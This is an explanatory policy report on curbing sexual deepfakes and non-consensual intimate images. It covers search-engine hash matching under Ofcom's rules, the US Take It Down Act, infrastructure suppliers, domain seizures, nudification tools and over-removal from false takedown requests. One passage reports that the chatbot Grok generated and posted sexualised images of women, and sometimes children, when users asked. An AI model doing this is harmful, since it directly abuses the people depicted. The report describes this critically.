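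ICS C8 applies to large general search services. DSIT explains that it covers them whatever the result of their own risk assessment, because Ofcom found that this material could spread widely through image results. A separate measure covers platforms where users post content, and Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* limits it to services with a medium or high risk of intimate image abuse. Under ICS C8, a search engine should check, within a reasonable time, the photographs and videos that UK users can already reach through its results. It should check new ones before they can appear, or as soon as practicable afterwards.

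The measure is a recommendation. A company that follows it counts as having met the relevant legal duty, and one that uses another method has to show that it works equally well. Companies that breach the legal duties can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide annual revenue, as Ofcom (2026) warned in September.

Ofcom calls a hash **verified** if somebody had determined, by the time it entered the database, that it came from an intimate image abuse picture. Any other hash is **unverified**. Irene's hash is unverified when it enters StopNCII's database, because the picture never left her phone.

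The first time an engine finds a match with an unverified hash, it should treat the match only as grounds for suspicion and review the picture. For later matches, and for matches with verified hashes, the engine may act automatically if it is confident enough in its system. If it changes its perceptual matching settings, the next match with an unverified hash counts as a first match. Irene's fake would therefore go through one review, and the engine could then hide further copies without another review.

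A search engine's operator also has to decide how close two hashes must be to count as a match. Ofcom asks for a balance between precision, the share of flagged pictures that really are abusive, and recall, the share of abusive pictures that the software flags. In an invented example, an index holds 1,000 abusive copies. A strict threshold flags 800 pictures, 792 of them correctly, so precision is 99% and recall is about 79%. A looser one flags 1,200 pictures, 900 of them correctly, so recall rises to 90% but precision falls to 75%. The looser threshold finds 108 more abusive copies but wrongly flags 292 more pictures.

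Ofcom does not set a number for either measure. It expects companies to consider how much of this material their service carries, how many flagged pictures are false positives, and how well they catch those mistakes. It also expects them to record the reasons for their choice and review the balance at least every six months.

People should also review an "appropriate proportion" of the matches. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) advises more review where a company uses unverified hashes or a loose threshold. It also advises checking some unflagged pictures, because reviewing matches alone cannot reveal copies the software missed. Its list of the effects of a wrong decision includes how far a result drops in the rankings, so a match may lead to demotion instead of de-indexing.

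It is too early to know how search engines have responded. By late October Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). The programme covers the duties of platforms where users post content, and focuses on adult sites and messaging services. DSIT also acknowledges having little robust quantitative evidence about the measure's effects. The laboratory tests show that software can recognise a copy, but they don't show that fewer people will see it.

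### New fakes and edited copies

Matching finds only pictures that somebody has already hashed. As *Traces of Abuse* (2026) points out, a former partner no longer has to take or obtain an explicit picture before publishing one. Irene's portrait is still on her employer's website, so someone could make a second fake tomorrow. Unless it looked almost the same as the first, its hash would be no closer to the first fake's hash than the hash of the beach picture is. She cannot protect herself by hashing the portrait in advance, because StopNCII accepts only nude or sexual images. Even if it did accept the portrait, a match would flag her employer's staff page.

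Supporters can reply that a new fake still has to find an audience. It starts at one address, whereas a picture that has circulated for months may be on forty sites, and blocking it undoes months of copying. I find this persuasive when most of the harm comes from strangers reposting one picture. It is much weaker when one man is determined to hurt Irene, because he can make another fake in minutes, and a recruiter who finds it will not care that it is new. Google's optional filter on similar searches may help more in that case, since it looks for explicit results whether or not the picture is already known.

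Software could also look for Irene's face instead of a particular picture, which would catch new fakes. But the engine would have to store her facial data, scan the faces in everybody else's pictures, and still work out which pictures she had agreed to. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* describes a range of matching methods, from exact file comparison through PDQ to machine learning that analyses what a picture shows. Ofcom's definition of perceptual hash matching excludes comparison by machine learning.

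StopNCII also warns that cropping or filters can defeat a match, and that people must hash an edited version separately. In the police test, one intrusive alteration put just over half of the copies beyond the threshold. McKeown and Buchanan found that some simple edits left a copy's fingerprint about as far from the original's as an unrelated picture's would be.

Engines can respond by storing extra hashes for altered versions of each picture. When Dalins and colleagues tried this on their hardest cases, the closest hash was about 57 bits away on average, so the threshold would have to rise to nearly 60, causing more false matches and slower searches. Other algorithms may cope better with editing. Of the six that McKeown and Buchanan tested, Apple's NeuralHash, which uses machine learning, was the least affected, although earlier researchers had fooled it with deliberate attacks.

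Platforms routinely resize and convert pictures, and PDQ handles those changes very well, but people who edit a picture specifically to get past a filter will often succeed. None of these tests measured how many reposts of real intimate images were edited for that purpose, so the recall of a working system could be far below the laboratory figures.

### Pictures the person has never seen

Irene could hash the fake because she had found it. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* pointed out that the system does not help when someone else holds a picture and the person shown has no copy. Someone who receives a threat with no picture attached is in this position. StopNCII encourages people to open a case when they fear that an image will be published, but they need the image to do so.

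The gap is widest for people who do not know that any picture exists. STV News reported on two women whose former partners had raped them while they were unconscious and, the women say, taken images without their knowledge. One said many women in her situation feel they need to start "trawling the internet" for pictures of themselves. An Ofcom official replied that under the new measures people would need to report an image only once. That is an improvement for someone who has the image, but it does not help these women find out whether images of them are online.

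The better reply is that someone other than the person in the picture can start the process of adding a hash. Under ICS C8, an engine that learns of an abusive image missing from its databases should take reasonable steps to get a hash added. It could learn of the image from a moderator who comes across it or from someone else's complaint, so the person shown might be protected without having to look at it. StopNCII, however, accepts submissions only from the person in the picture. This also depends on somebody recognising the picture as abuse, and people may mistake a secretly taken photograph or a good fake for ordinary pornography.

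### False and malicious hashes

StopNCII never sees the pictures, so it cannot check them. Anyone could claim to appear in a photograph of a politician at a party, hash it and submit the hash. Several respondents to Ofcom's consultation raised a similar concern, that databases of unverified hashes would lead companies to flag pictures that are not intimate image abuse.

Accidental false matches are also a problem at scale. If an engine compared ten billion pictures with a million hashes, it would make 10¹⁶ comparisons, and an error rate of one in a trillion would produce 10,000 false matches.

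Reviewing the first match easily resolves the politician's case, because a moderator can see at once that the party photograph is not intimate. Under ICS C8, companies should also remove a hash from their databases once they determine that it does not belong there. If the software matches a lawful photograph to a hash that differs from the photograph's own in 28 bits, the reviewer should reject the match. But the hash may still come from a real victim's picture, and deleting it would leave her unprotected. So Ofcom lets a company use a perceptual match to conclude that a hash does not belong only if it reasonably believes that the two hashes are identical.

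Lawful nude pictures are harder to judge. Someone trying to damage a model's business, for example, could hash a photograph she agreed to publish. The reviewer would see a nude adult, as expected, and might have no way of knowing whether she consented. If the reviewer wrongly approves the block, the search engine may automatically hide the photograph at every address where it appears. Ofcom wants companies to recheck samples of their decisions and to accept complaints from the people affected, but the model can complain only after she notices that her pictures have disappeared from the results.

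## The case for acting on hosts and tools instead

Hash matching can track one picture from site to site, but it doesn't stop anyone from making another. People who want the law to target hosts and tools make the same objection to hiding search results. After Google de-indexes the fake of Irene, the foreign site still hosts it and benefits from the visitors, and the nudification tool is still available to new customers.

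Fakes take only minutes to make, and Ding and colleagues call current prevention a game of whack-a-mole. They sort the technologies involved into 11 categories with five roles: creating the images, distributing them, helping people discover them, supplying infrastructure and collecting the money. Search engines are one category, so a remedy confined to search does not act on the other ten. Ding and Suresh (2025) had already pointed out that takedown laws address only the later stages, when people distribute and view the images.

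Counting categories doesn't show how much each one matters, and for a recruiter who types Irene's name, search is nearly the only way to reach the page. But the recruiter would find nothing if the page did not exist. On this view, the law should put duties on whoever publishes the picture, on the companies that keep the site running and on the makers of the tools.

### A request and 48 hours

The criminal part of the US Take It Down Act took effect when the act became law on May 19, 2025. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of someone, real or fake, without consent. In September 2026 the first man convicted under it received 15 years in prison, though his crimes also included real images and threats of violence. Federal prosecutors have also charged two men in New York over thousands of fakes. The victims include acquaintances of the defendants as well as celebrities and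 elected officials, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*.

Section 3, the removal part, took effect a year later. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces it. Suppose somebody posts the fake of Irene on a US video-sharing site.

1. Irene, or someone she authorises, sends the site a signed request that identifies the picture and states that she did not consent to its publication. She does not need an account there.
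2. The site has 48 hours from receiving a valid request to remove the picture. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, which she does not have to find herself.
3. The FTC advises sites to give each request a number, and to tell the person that the picture has gone or why it has not.
4. If the 48 hours pass without result, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advises her to report the site through a dedicated complaint page. The penalty can reach $53,088 per violation, as the FTC (2026) warned when enforcement began.

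The duty to remove copies covers identical copies, and one that somebody has resized may not count. The FTC only suggests that sites use hashes to stop a removed picture from reappearing, and share those hashes with StopNCII. Irene may therefore have to make a new request if somebody uploads the fake again. The Act also protects sites that remove a picture in good faith, and critics think this will lead sites to take down lawful pictures too.

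The UK's own 48-hour rule, in the Crime and Policing Act, depends on a report, like the American rule and unlike Ofcom's matching measures. Parts of a UK Act often come into force at different times, so anyone relying on the deadline should check whether it applies yet. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the online harms research organisation ISD, acknowledges that recent UK legislation covers both making and sharing such images, but finds significant gaps in its scope and enforcement.

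### Whether the Act covers a search engine

Section 3 applies only to a "covered platform". According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, this means a website, online service or app that serves the public and either "primarily provides" a forum for user-generated content, such as messages, videos and images, or makes non-consensual intimate images available "in the regular course of its trade or business". Email and broadband providers are exempt, and so are services that mainly offer content they have selected themselves.

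Google Search does not fit the first test well, because users do not post to it. Google owns services where people post, such as YouTube, but Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, think the test applies to each service separately. If so, YouTube's status does not affect Search, although they add that nobody yet knows how broadly the FTC will interpret "service".

Irene has a better argument under the second test. According to the FTC's guide for businesses, it covers a business that regularly "publishes, curates, hosts, or furnishes" such content. A search engine that ranks pages and shows thumbnails of their pictures could be said to curate or furnish those pictures. In Oh's searches for fakes of public figures, a dedicated site almost always appeared on the first page of results, which seems frequent enough to count as "regularly".

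Google could answer that its regular business is general search, and that its policy forbids these images and it removes them on request. The test would then cover only sites that trade in such images. Neither the FTC's examples of covered services (social media, messaging, image and video sharing, and gaming) nor the list of exemptions mentions search.

The narrower reading seems more likely to win, since the broader one could make almost any large service that repeatedly carries such images a covered platform, leaving the first test nearly redundant. Under the broader reading, "removal" by a search engine would presumably mean de-indexing within 48 hours. Until somebody settles the question, Irene can ask Google to act under its own policy but cannot count on a federal deadline.

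### Fifty fakes on X

Researchers can more easily test whether a legal duty changes what platforms do. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, by a team led from the University of Michigan. The team generated realistic nude images of five people who do not exist and posted 50 of them from ten new accounts. They reported 25 as non-consensual nudity under X's own policy and the other 25 as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that requires platforms to act promptly on valid notices.

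| | Copyright report | Non-consensual nudity report |
|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Images removed | 25, all within 25 hours | 0 in three weeks |
| Accounts that posted them | All 5 temporarily suspended | No action against any of the 5 |

The pictures were of the same kind, so the difference almost certainly came from how they were reported. Qiwei and colleagues concluded that victims needed a dedicated federal law. The US now has one, and X is plainly a forum for user-generated content. If the FTC counted each ignored request as a violation, ignoring 25 could cost a platform about $1.3 million.

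Irene could not have used the faster route, a DMCA notice, because copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, and her employer's photographer took her portrait. A notice also requires the sender's full name and address, which many victims would rather not give.

The experiment covered one platform, with new accounts and images that few people saw, and the researchers published it 20 months before Section 3 took effect. Repeating it under the new law would be much more informative about X today. Later evidence is less exact. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of sexual images on X, cites 2026 research that found platforms' reporting processes often opaque, hostile and ineffective for victim-survivors. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks the new US and UK rules make improvement more possible, if regulators enforce them.

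### The companies behind the sites

X has a legal department and assets to lose, but the site that ignored Irene may have neither, and the FTC can't easily fine an operator it can't identify. Even that operator needs other companies, though. The domain name system translates the site's address into the location of a server, a delivery network often passes the pages on, and the browser checks a security certificate before it opens an encrypted connection. Many of the companies behind these services are large, easy to find and subject to their own published rules.

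*The Backbone of Abuse*, a paper by Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale that appeared on September 30, 2026, examines which companies supply sites that host AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). According to Cole (2026), in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*, the researchers collected 400 web addresses in February and March through keyword searches and alerts. Of these, 88 were sites hosting AI-generated NCII, and 38 of the 88 were dedicated to it. They then used web-analysis tools to identify each site's suppliers.

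Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) gives the counts for the dedicated sites. Some totals differ from 38 because some sites use several suppliers for one service and the tools could not always identify a supplier.

| Service | Most common supplier | Count | If that supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Cloudflare | 33 of 43 identifications | Pages go offline until the operator moves them |
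| Domain name system | Cloudflare | 34 of 39 identifications | The address fails until the operator switches |
| Security certificate | Google | 31 of 38 sites | Browsers warn visitors until another issuer steps in |
| Domain registration | Namecheap | 13 of 38 sites | The operator must move the name or register a new one |
| Advertising | Google | 20 of 40 identifications | The operator loses income |

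Supporters of source action can point out that few companies appear in the table. One decision by Cloudflare could disrupt most of the 38 sites at once, and most of these sites held thousands of abusive files. Cloudflare also has the means to act. Its report for the first half of 2025 lists 1,475 terminations involving child sexual abuse material, but none in a separate category for voluntary domain terminations.

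The last column shows the weak point of the argument, which is that an operator can replace most of these suppliers, some of them within hours. The hosting figures may also be misleading, because analysis tools can mistake a delivery network, which sits between visitors and the server where the files are stored, for the host. If a delivery network such as Cloudflare dropped a site, the files would remain on the original server. Losing advertising may hurt an operator for longer, since fewer companies will pay to appear beside this material.

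Some of the companies reject the description. WordPress.org, whose software ran many of the sites, told Cole that it supplies open-source software and does not host the sites. Farid replied that WordPress.com, a related business, does host websites. Google said that it could not investigate without the list of domains, and that it blocks advertising on such sites. Cloudflare, Proton and Namecheap did not respond.

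The researchers also found 34 of the 38 dedicated sites within the first two pages of Google results, 20 of them on the first page. They searched for terms ranging from words in a site's name to its full address, so the result shows that people who already have a site in mind can reach it easily, but not how often a search for a victim's name leads there.

### Seizing the address

Prosecutors can go further than suppliers enforcing their terms of service. In June 2026, US authorities seized two domains under a federal warrant, the first seizure under the Take It Down Act. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared evidence with France, and French police arrested a man in Nice on June 10. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos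 of 14,000 people, and 4 million views a month, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

To get the same result through requests, each of those 14,000 people would have had to learn about the site and report her own pictures. Both addresses, which now lead to a law enforcement notice, ended in .com. An American company runs the .com registry, so a US court can have a .com address redirected wherever the server is. An operator can avoid this by choosing an ending that another country controls.

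Three months later the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced that it had seized the domains of 12 websites under a court order (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). The sites showed deepfake porn of about 1,200 people, most of them public figures. *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reports that the case began with one woman's complaint and that prosecutors had not charged anyone. The District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, said he was interested in "the infrastructure of crime", starting with the people who host the content.

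Bragg relied on a New York law. According to Cole (2026), in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, he told victims that his office could act "as long as that website is accessible from Manhattan". That could include the foreign site with the fake of Irene, even if she has never been to New York. Prosecutors are much less certain to take up a site for one accountant, although the complaint that led to the 12 seizures also came from one person.

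Seizing a domain takes away a site's address, but copies of the files may survive elsewhere and search engines may keep listing the old pages for a time. Users can also move. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* that activity spread to other sites after MrDeepfakes, a very large site for such images, closed in 2025.

### The tools, and the case of Grok

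Closing the tools would prevent new fakes from being made, which neither removal nor search suppression can do. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites in 2024. By June 2025, ten were offline or inaccessible in California, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reports that one company accepted a permanent ban on running such sites and paid $100,000.

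That penalty is small relative to what this trade earns. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, examined 85 nudification sites in July 2025 and estimated that they earned up to $36 million a year (*AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*). Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of them. Demand held up after the San Francisco closures. Ten leading tools drew more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. Those may not be the tools the city sued, so the figures don't isolate the lawsuit's effect.

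People who make a picture with an image tool normally have to find somewhere to post it. In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X, removed that step. Users asked it to put women, and sometimes children, in bikinis or otherwise undress them, and it posted the results in the comments on X. Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) cite an estimate of 3 million sexual images.

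If somebody did this to a photograph that Irene had posted of herself, the fake would appear under her own post, where her friends and clients would see it without searching. De-indexing the page would therefore help her very little. Even the 48-hour rule would be slow by comparison, because the same user could ask for another image a minute after X deleted the first. But a single company could have made the chatbot refuse such requests, without needing an offshore host to cooperate. This is the clearest example of a harm that only the maker of the tool could easily prevent.

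Techdirt, a technology news site, reports that Musk at first joined in, asking Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini, and later said that people who used Grok illegally would "suffer consequences". Police have since arrested several users over images of children. People shown in the images have sued xAI, which in turn sued a user.

Minnesota tried to ban nudification technology in 2026, and xAI went to court in July to block the law as unconstitutional. Techdirt's Mike Masnick thinks such tools deserve contempt, but he judged the law so broad that xAI was probably right. A law against these tools has to distinguish them from ordinary image editors, which is harder than recognising a fake once it exists.

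### The reply from those who would hide results

Supporters of suppression mostly accept that deleting a page is better than hiding it, but they object to the wait. In February 2026, federal investigators interviewed one woman from the site they seized that June. At 4 million views a month, the site would have had roughly 16 million views in between.

Irene's invented page, which gets 1,000 views a month, or 640 with its results suppressed, shows how much the wait matters.

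| When the host removes the page | Views before removal, results not hidden | Views before removal, results hidden from day one | Views avoided by hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 48 hours | 67 | 43 | 24 |
| After six months | 6,000 | 3,840 | 2,160 |
| Never | 1,000 a month | 640 a month | 360 a month |

Hiding the results adds almost nothing if the platform meets the 48-hour deadline, and Irene might as well put the effort elsewhere. If the host takes months, hiding them matters a great deal, especially when recruiters and acquaintances search for her name. She can't know on the first day how quickly the host will act, but one that doesn't answer the first letter will probably be slow.

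The other half of the reply is that some hosts are offshore. Even at South Korea's support center, more than a quarter of deletion requests failed in 2025. If Irene did as well with her twelve addresses, three or four would stay up. Success can also be limited to one place, as with the San Francisco sites that became unreachable only from California. A search engine with offices in Irene's country can act on all of these pages without their operators' help.

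A victim or a government can use both approaches. In August 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to search engines and payment companies at the same time, asking both to do more about sexual deepfakes, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Attorney General Treg Taylor Joins Bipartisan Coalition* (2025). For a victim, the main trade-off is time. Because a deleted page drops out of every search engine, twelve successful requests to hosts could replace her 36 search removals. She could ask Google to hide all twelve pages on the first day and write to the hosts next. She would then need to contact the other two engines only about the three or four pages still online.

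## The case for restraint: lawful speech, mistakes and false requests

The form that lets Irene ask Google to hide twelve pages in one day is free and open to everyone, including people who want to hide something true. People who want to keep suppression narrow don't usually dispute the harm she suffers. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, Miers (2025) called NCII a serious and gendered harm, but also called the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Twelve groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Freedom of the Press Foundation, had made a similar case to US senators in CDT's *Concerns Regarding the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The Act probably doesn't cover search engines, but most of their argument applies to any system in which a company hides material in response to a complaint.

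### A company as judge

A person who asks a court to suppress an article normally has to produce evidence, and the publisher can respond in public, whereas a request to Google is made on a form and decided by an employee or a program. Keller spent ten years as a lawyer at Google, where she led the legal work on web search. *Statement of Daphne Keller* (Keller, 2026), her testimony to a US Senate committee, says that a platform's "safest, cheapest, and easiest course is simply to honor every claim". If Google wrongly hides an article, it loses one result among billions, but if it wrongly refuses a request, it may face a lawsuit. It also rarely knows the facts. Keller gives the example of a report of local corruption, which a platform cannot verify and has little reason to investigate.

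Some experimental evidence supports this. Stanford CIS's *Empirical Evidence of Over-Removal by Internet Companies Under Intermediary Liability Laws* (2021) describes a test by the Dutch group Bits of Freedom, which posted a famous 19th-century essay through ten internet providers and then sent each a false copyright complaint. Seven took the essay down, although its copyright had long expired. The test dates from 2004 and involved no search engine. Keller, who compiled the list of studies, noted that most of them concern copyright, that many of the researchers were particularly interested in free expression, and that there is much less data on companies that wrongly refuse removal requests.

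The experiment on X helps fill that gap. X acted on every copyright report, which had a federal removal law behind it, and ignored every report of non-consensual nudity, which had no such law at the time. Keller's account of the incentives fits both results. It also implies that a stronger legal duty to remove NCII would help victims but produce more mistakes.

Google refuses many requests. Keller told the senators that Google had judged nearly half of the 7.8 million pages named in right-to-be-forgotten claims to be legally invalid targets, which she offered as a sign of how common improper claims are. Outsiders can't easily check Google's decisions to grant or refuse requests, because the requests are private.

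Publishers often can't check delistings either, and they can't appeal against one they don't know about. Google used to tell sites when it delisted their pages, but stopped after Sweden's highest administrative court ruled that doing so breached the requester's privacy, according to JMW Solicitors' *Google’s Scandi-lous New Approach*.

### Deadlines, filters and rare pages

The CDT letter objected that the criminal part of the Take It Down Act has exceptions for consensual commercial pornography and matters of public concern, while the removal part has neither. A rival could therefore report a video that an adult performer chose to publish, and a moderator would have 48 hours to decide whether she had consented. The difficulty of judging consent also makes malicious hashes hard to catch.

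Satire is at risk for a similar reason. In early 2025, screens in a US government department showed a fake video of Donald Trump kissing Elon Musk's feet. EFF argued that the removal rule was broad enough to cover the video, though few people would call it an intimate image. When the House passed the bill, EFF added that Trump had said he would use the law against his critics. It also said platforms would rely on automated filters, which often flag legal material.

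The trouble with filters is partly arithmetical. In an invented example, a search engine holds 10 million pages with pictures of people, and 1,000 of them carry a sexual deepfake. A filter guesses from each page's pictures and text whether it is one of the 1,000. It catches 95% of the unlawful pages and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the lawful ones, which sounds accurate. The share of hidden pages that are unlawful is

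p × c / [p × c + (1 − p) × e]

where p is the share of all pages that are unlawful, c is the share of those that the filter catches, and e is the share of lawful pages that it flags by mistake. Here p is 0.0001, and the result is about 0.019. The filter hides 950 unlawful pages and nearly 50,000 lawful ones.

The table applies the same filter to three collections, each containing 1,000 unlawful pages.

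| Pages checked | Unlawful share | Unlawful pages hidden | Lawful pages hidden | Lawful share of what is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 with pictures of people | 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 49,995 | 98% |
| 20,000 on sites with many fakes | 1 in 20 | 950 | 95 | 9% |
| 1,250 that people have reported | 4 in 5 | 950 | 1 | 0.1% |

Even if human reviewers checked every page flagged in the first row and judged 95% of them correctly, they would still hide about 2,500 lawful pages and about 900 unlawful ones. Without review, the filter would hide at least as many unlawful pages as lawful ones only if it wrongly hid no more than about one lawful page in 10,500.

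This is a strong argument against searching a whole index for new fakes by their appearance, but a much weaker one against hash matching, because software that compares pictures with a known image makes far fewer mistakes per page. The last row makes reports look better than they should. It assumes that the filter is as accurate with dishonest requests as with honest mistakes, but a person who wants to hide a true story will try to make the request look genuine.

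### Forged judgments

Much of what outsiders know about dishonest requests comes from Lumen, a Harvard database to which Google and other companies send copies of removal notices. Lumen had collected about 35 million notices by the time Harvard Law School's *Shine On* appeared. Submission is voluntary in the United States.

Law professor Eugene Volokh used Lumen to study court orders. Google often de-indexes a page when somebody sends it a judgment that the page is libellous, although US law does not require this. In 2016 it de-indexed a business reporter's article after receiving a purported Florida judgment against her. The company named as the plaintiff had never sued her, and the case number belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles* gives his count of suspect orders, most of them from 2012 to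 October 2016.

| What was wrong with the order | Cases | Could Google tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody apparently forged it | Over 90 | Usually, by checking court records |
| The lawsuit was real, but the defendant apparently did not exist | About 30 | Not easily |
| A real defendant apparently confessed to writing somebody else's page | Over 30 | Not easily |
| Nobody made a real effort to find the defendant | About 60 | Not easily |
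| It listed official documents or news articles the defendant had not written | About 10 | Perhaps, by reading the pages |

Volokh compares these 200 or more cases with about 700 orders that looked legitimate, so more than a fifth of the total was suspect. Harvard Law School's *Shedding light on fraudulent takedown notices*, an earlier account of the work, includes nearly 200 suspect orders in the 700, which would be more than a quarter. Volokh believes that Google spotted and ignored most of the forgeries. The middle rows are more worrying because a real judge had signed those orders.

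Some of this was done for profit. Reputation firms charge clients to get unflattering pages removed, and Lumen (2017) reported that the Texas attorney general took action against a California company that sold falsified court orders. Someone later sent Google a false copyright claim against Volokh's study of these schemes, but Google kept the study in its results.

### False copyright claims

A false copyright claim is easier to make than a forgery because it needs no court. Typically, somebody copies a critical article onto another site, gives the copy an earlier date, and tells Google that the original was copied from it. Some journalists have lost their own work to such claims (Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic, 2020).

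Tax Policy Associates, a British research group, was the target of a false takedown request after it had criticised a public relations firm. In *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024), the group traced 180 identically worded notices in Lumen, a database of takedown requests, from senders that appeared not to exist. They targeted material including court records and reports of sexual misconduct allegations. Nobody has established who sent the notices, but the method resembled one that Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation firm, had used on a large scale, according to journalists' investigations.

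A notice in Lumen proves only that somebody sent it, so the raw counts can mislead. Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022) reported that Shreya Tewari, a Lumen researcher, found nearly 34,000 notices that appeared to use backdated copies. Masson, writing for a Canadian law school's blog, adds that 99.2% of them failed and about 300 succeeded between June 2019 and January 2022.

That detection rate is impressive, but sending another notice costs almost nothing. At a success rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 100 notices has about a 55% chance that at least one gets through, if each attempt is independent. The true success rate may also be higher, because Tewari looked for a known technique and could not count frauds that nobody recognised. After *The Wall Street Journal* investigated the same technique in 2020, Google restored 52,000 links.

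False copyright claims still get articles removed from Google's search results. In June 2026 Google delisted an article in Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, after someone claimed that it copied a Reddit post, which was about something else. Waugh (2026), in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*, reports that the same sender had filed more than 10,000 requests, and that freelancers file such requests for as little as €20 each. Google restored the article after a few days but had never told Press Gazette about the removal, which search professionals noticed. Google has said that the vast majority of its copyright removals come from senders with a record of valid requests.

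Between May 7 and June 23, 2025, somebody targeted three articles without a forged order or a copyright claim, by abusing the Google tool that refreshes outdated results. Irene would use the same tool after a host deleted the fake. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Censorship whac-a-mole* reports that the person filed nine requests against one of the Foundation's articles and 21 against two by the journalist Jack Poulson. All three articles concerned an executive's sealed arrest or the efforts to suppress reporting on it. The Foundation's article disappeared from Google even for searches of its exact headline. Google fixed the fault after the Foundation complained, and blocked two more attempts that August.

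### Rules that spread to other uses

Critics also expect a system built for intimate images to be put to other uses, as copyright removal already has been. Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren, in a study listed by Keller, examined copyright removal requests to Google about 9,890 addresses on Israeli sites and found that 66% concerned damage to somebody's reputation. Most of those came from one abusive sender. The right to be forgotten began with search engines, and national authorities have since developed versions that apply to publishers, according to Media Defence, a press freedom organisation. In India, an approach that courts developed for intimate images now helps people who have been acquitted.

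Spread alone doesn't prove abuse, and an acquitted man may have a very good reason to want his name out of search. The danger is greater with demotion, because there is no notice to show that a page has dropped to the fourth screen. Keller argues that the US constitution forbids lawmakers to make platforms demote lawful speech that the state dislikes, but that would not stop a company from choosing to demote it. Google demotes sites with many removals for explicit fakes, so a run of successful false reports against a lawful adult site might push down all its pages.

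### What the replies settle

Supporters of suppression have a convincing answer when the material really is a sexual deepfake of a private person, since nobody needs to see the fake of Irene to take part in public life. Citron and Penney (2024) class non-consensual intimate images with stalking and threats as speech that US law may punish, but treat misinformation as protected. The CDT letter also accepts that a remedy for such images is a worthy aim.

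The documented frauds are also weaker evidence about Google's form for sexual images than about its other forms. A corrupt official can claim that a news report violates copyright, but if the official reports it as a sexual image, a reviewer who opens the page will see that it is not a nude picture. Reviewers would still face disputes over consent, which matter mainly to adult performers, and news reports that reproduce part of an image. This argument is much weaker for defamatory fakes, because anyone embarrassed by a true story can call it fabricated, and a reviewer can't settle that by looking at the page.

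Delisting is also milder than deletion. Freedom of the Press Foundation's article stayed on its own site and at the top of other search engines' results throughout. A report of a struck-off solicitor, once delisted for his name, would still come up for someone researching professional discipline. But his next client will type his name, just as Irene's recruiter types hers. Delisting protects Irene because it hides the page from people who search her name, and for the same reason it can do real damage when the page is true.

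Appeals correct some mistakes. Tax Policy Associates got its article back by filing a counter-notice. In a French government survey, also on Keller's list, 58% of people whose uploads a platform had blocked challenged the latest decision, and 56% of those challenges succeeded, so about a third of the blocked uploads came back. The other 42% never challenged, and some of their uploads were probably blocked by mistake too. When Jon Penney put hypothetical cases to 1,296 people, only 34% said they would contest a removal they thought was wrong, and women were less willing than men.

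All of these people knew about the removal, but many publishers do not know that Google has hidden their pages. Notifying them is the obvious safeguard, though it could hurt Irene, because the foreign host could advertise that someone had complained about her page. Google could notify established news publishers and leave out sites that trade in fakes. However, Sweden's ruling is an obstacle even to that for right-to-be-forgotten requests, and if a page is about one person, any notice would reveal who had asked.

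Auditing runs into the same conflict. Lumen explains that a notice is meaningless for research without the sender's identity and the reported web address, and Volokh could not have found the false lawsuits without such details. But publishing these details exposed Korean victims' names and workplaces. Requests about sexual images need an auditor, such as a regulator, who can inspect a sample in confidence. Researchers could keep access to most requests to hide news articles.

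Another approach makes platforms pay for mistaken removals. Fiala and Husovec, also in Keller's list, tested a system in which a creator pays a deposit to take a removal to an outside body, and the platform has to refund it if the creator wins. In their experiment, this discouraged blanket removal and increased the number of correct decisions. It works against the incentive Keller describes, but only for people who learn of the removal and can afford the deposit.

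Tax Policy Associates proposes that Google check the identity of anyone who files a copyright claim, as it does when people take control of the panel of facts shown beside their name. That would make it much harder to file claims in the names of invented companies. Requiring the same check for reports of sexual images would deter victims who already keep the abuse to themselves, so it makes more sense to require it only from people who want an article hidden.

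## Does demotion reduce the number of people who see the material?

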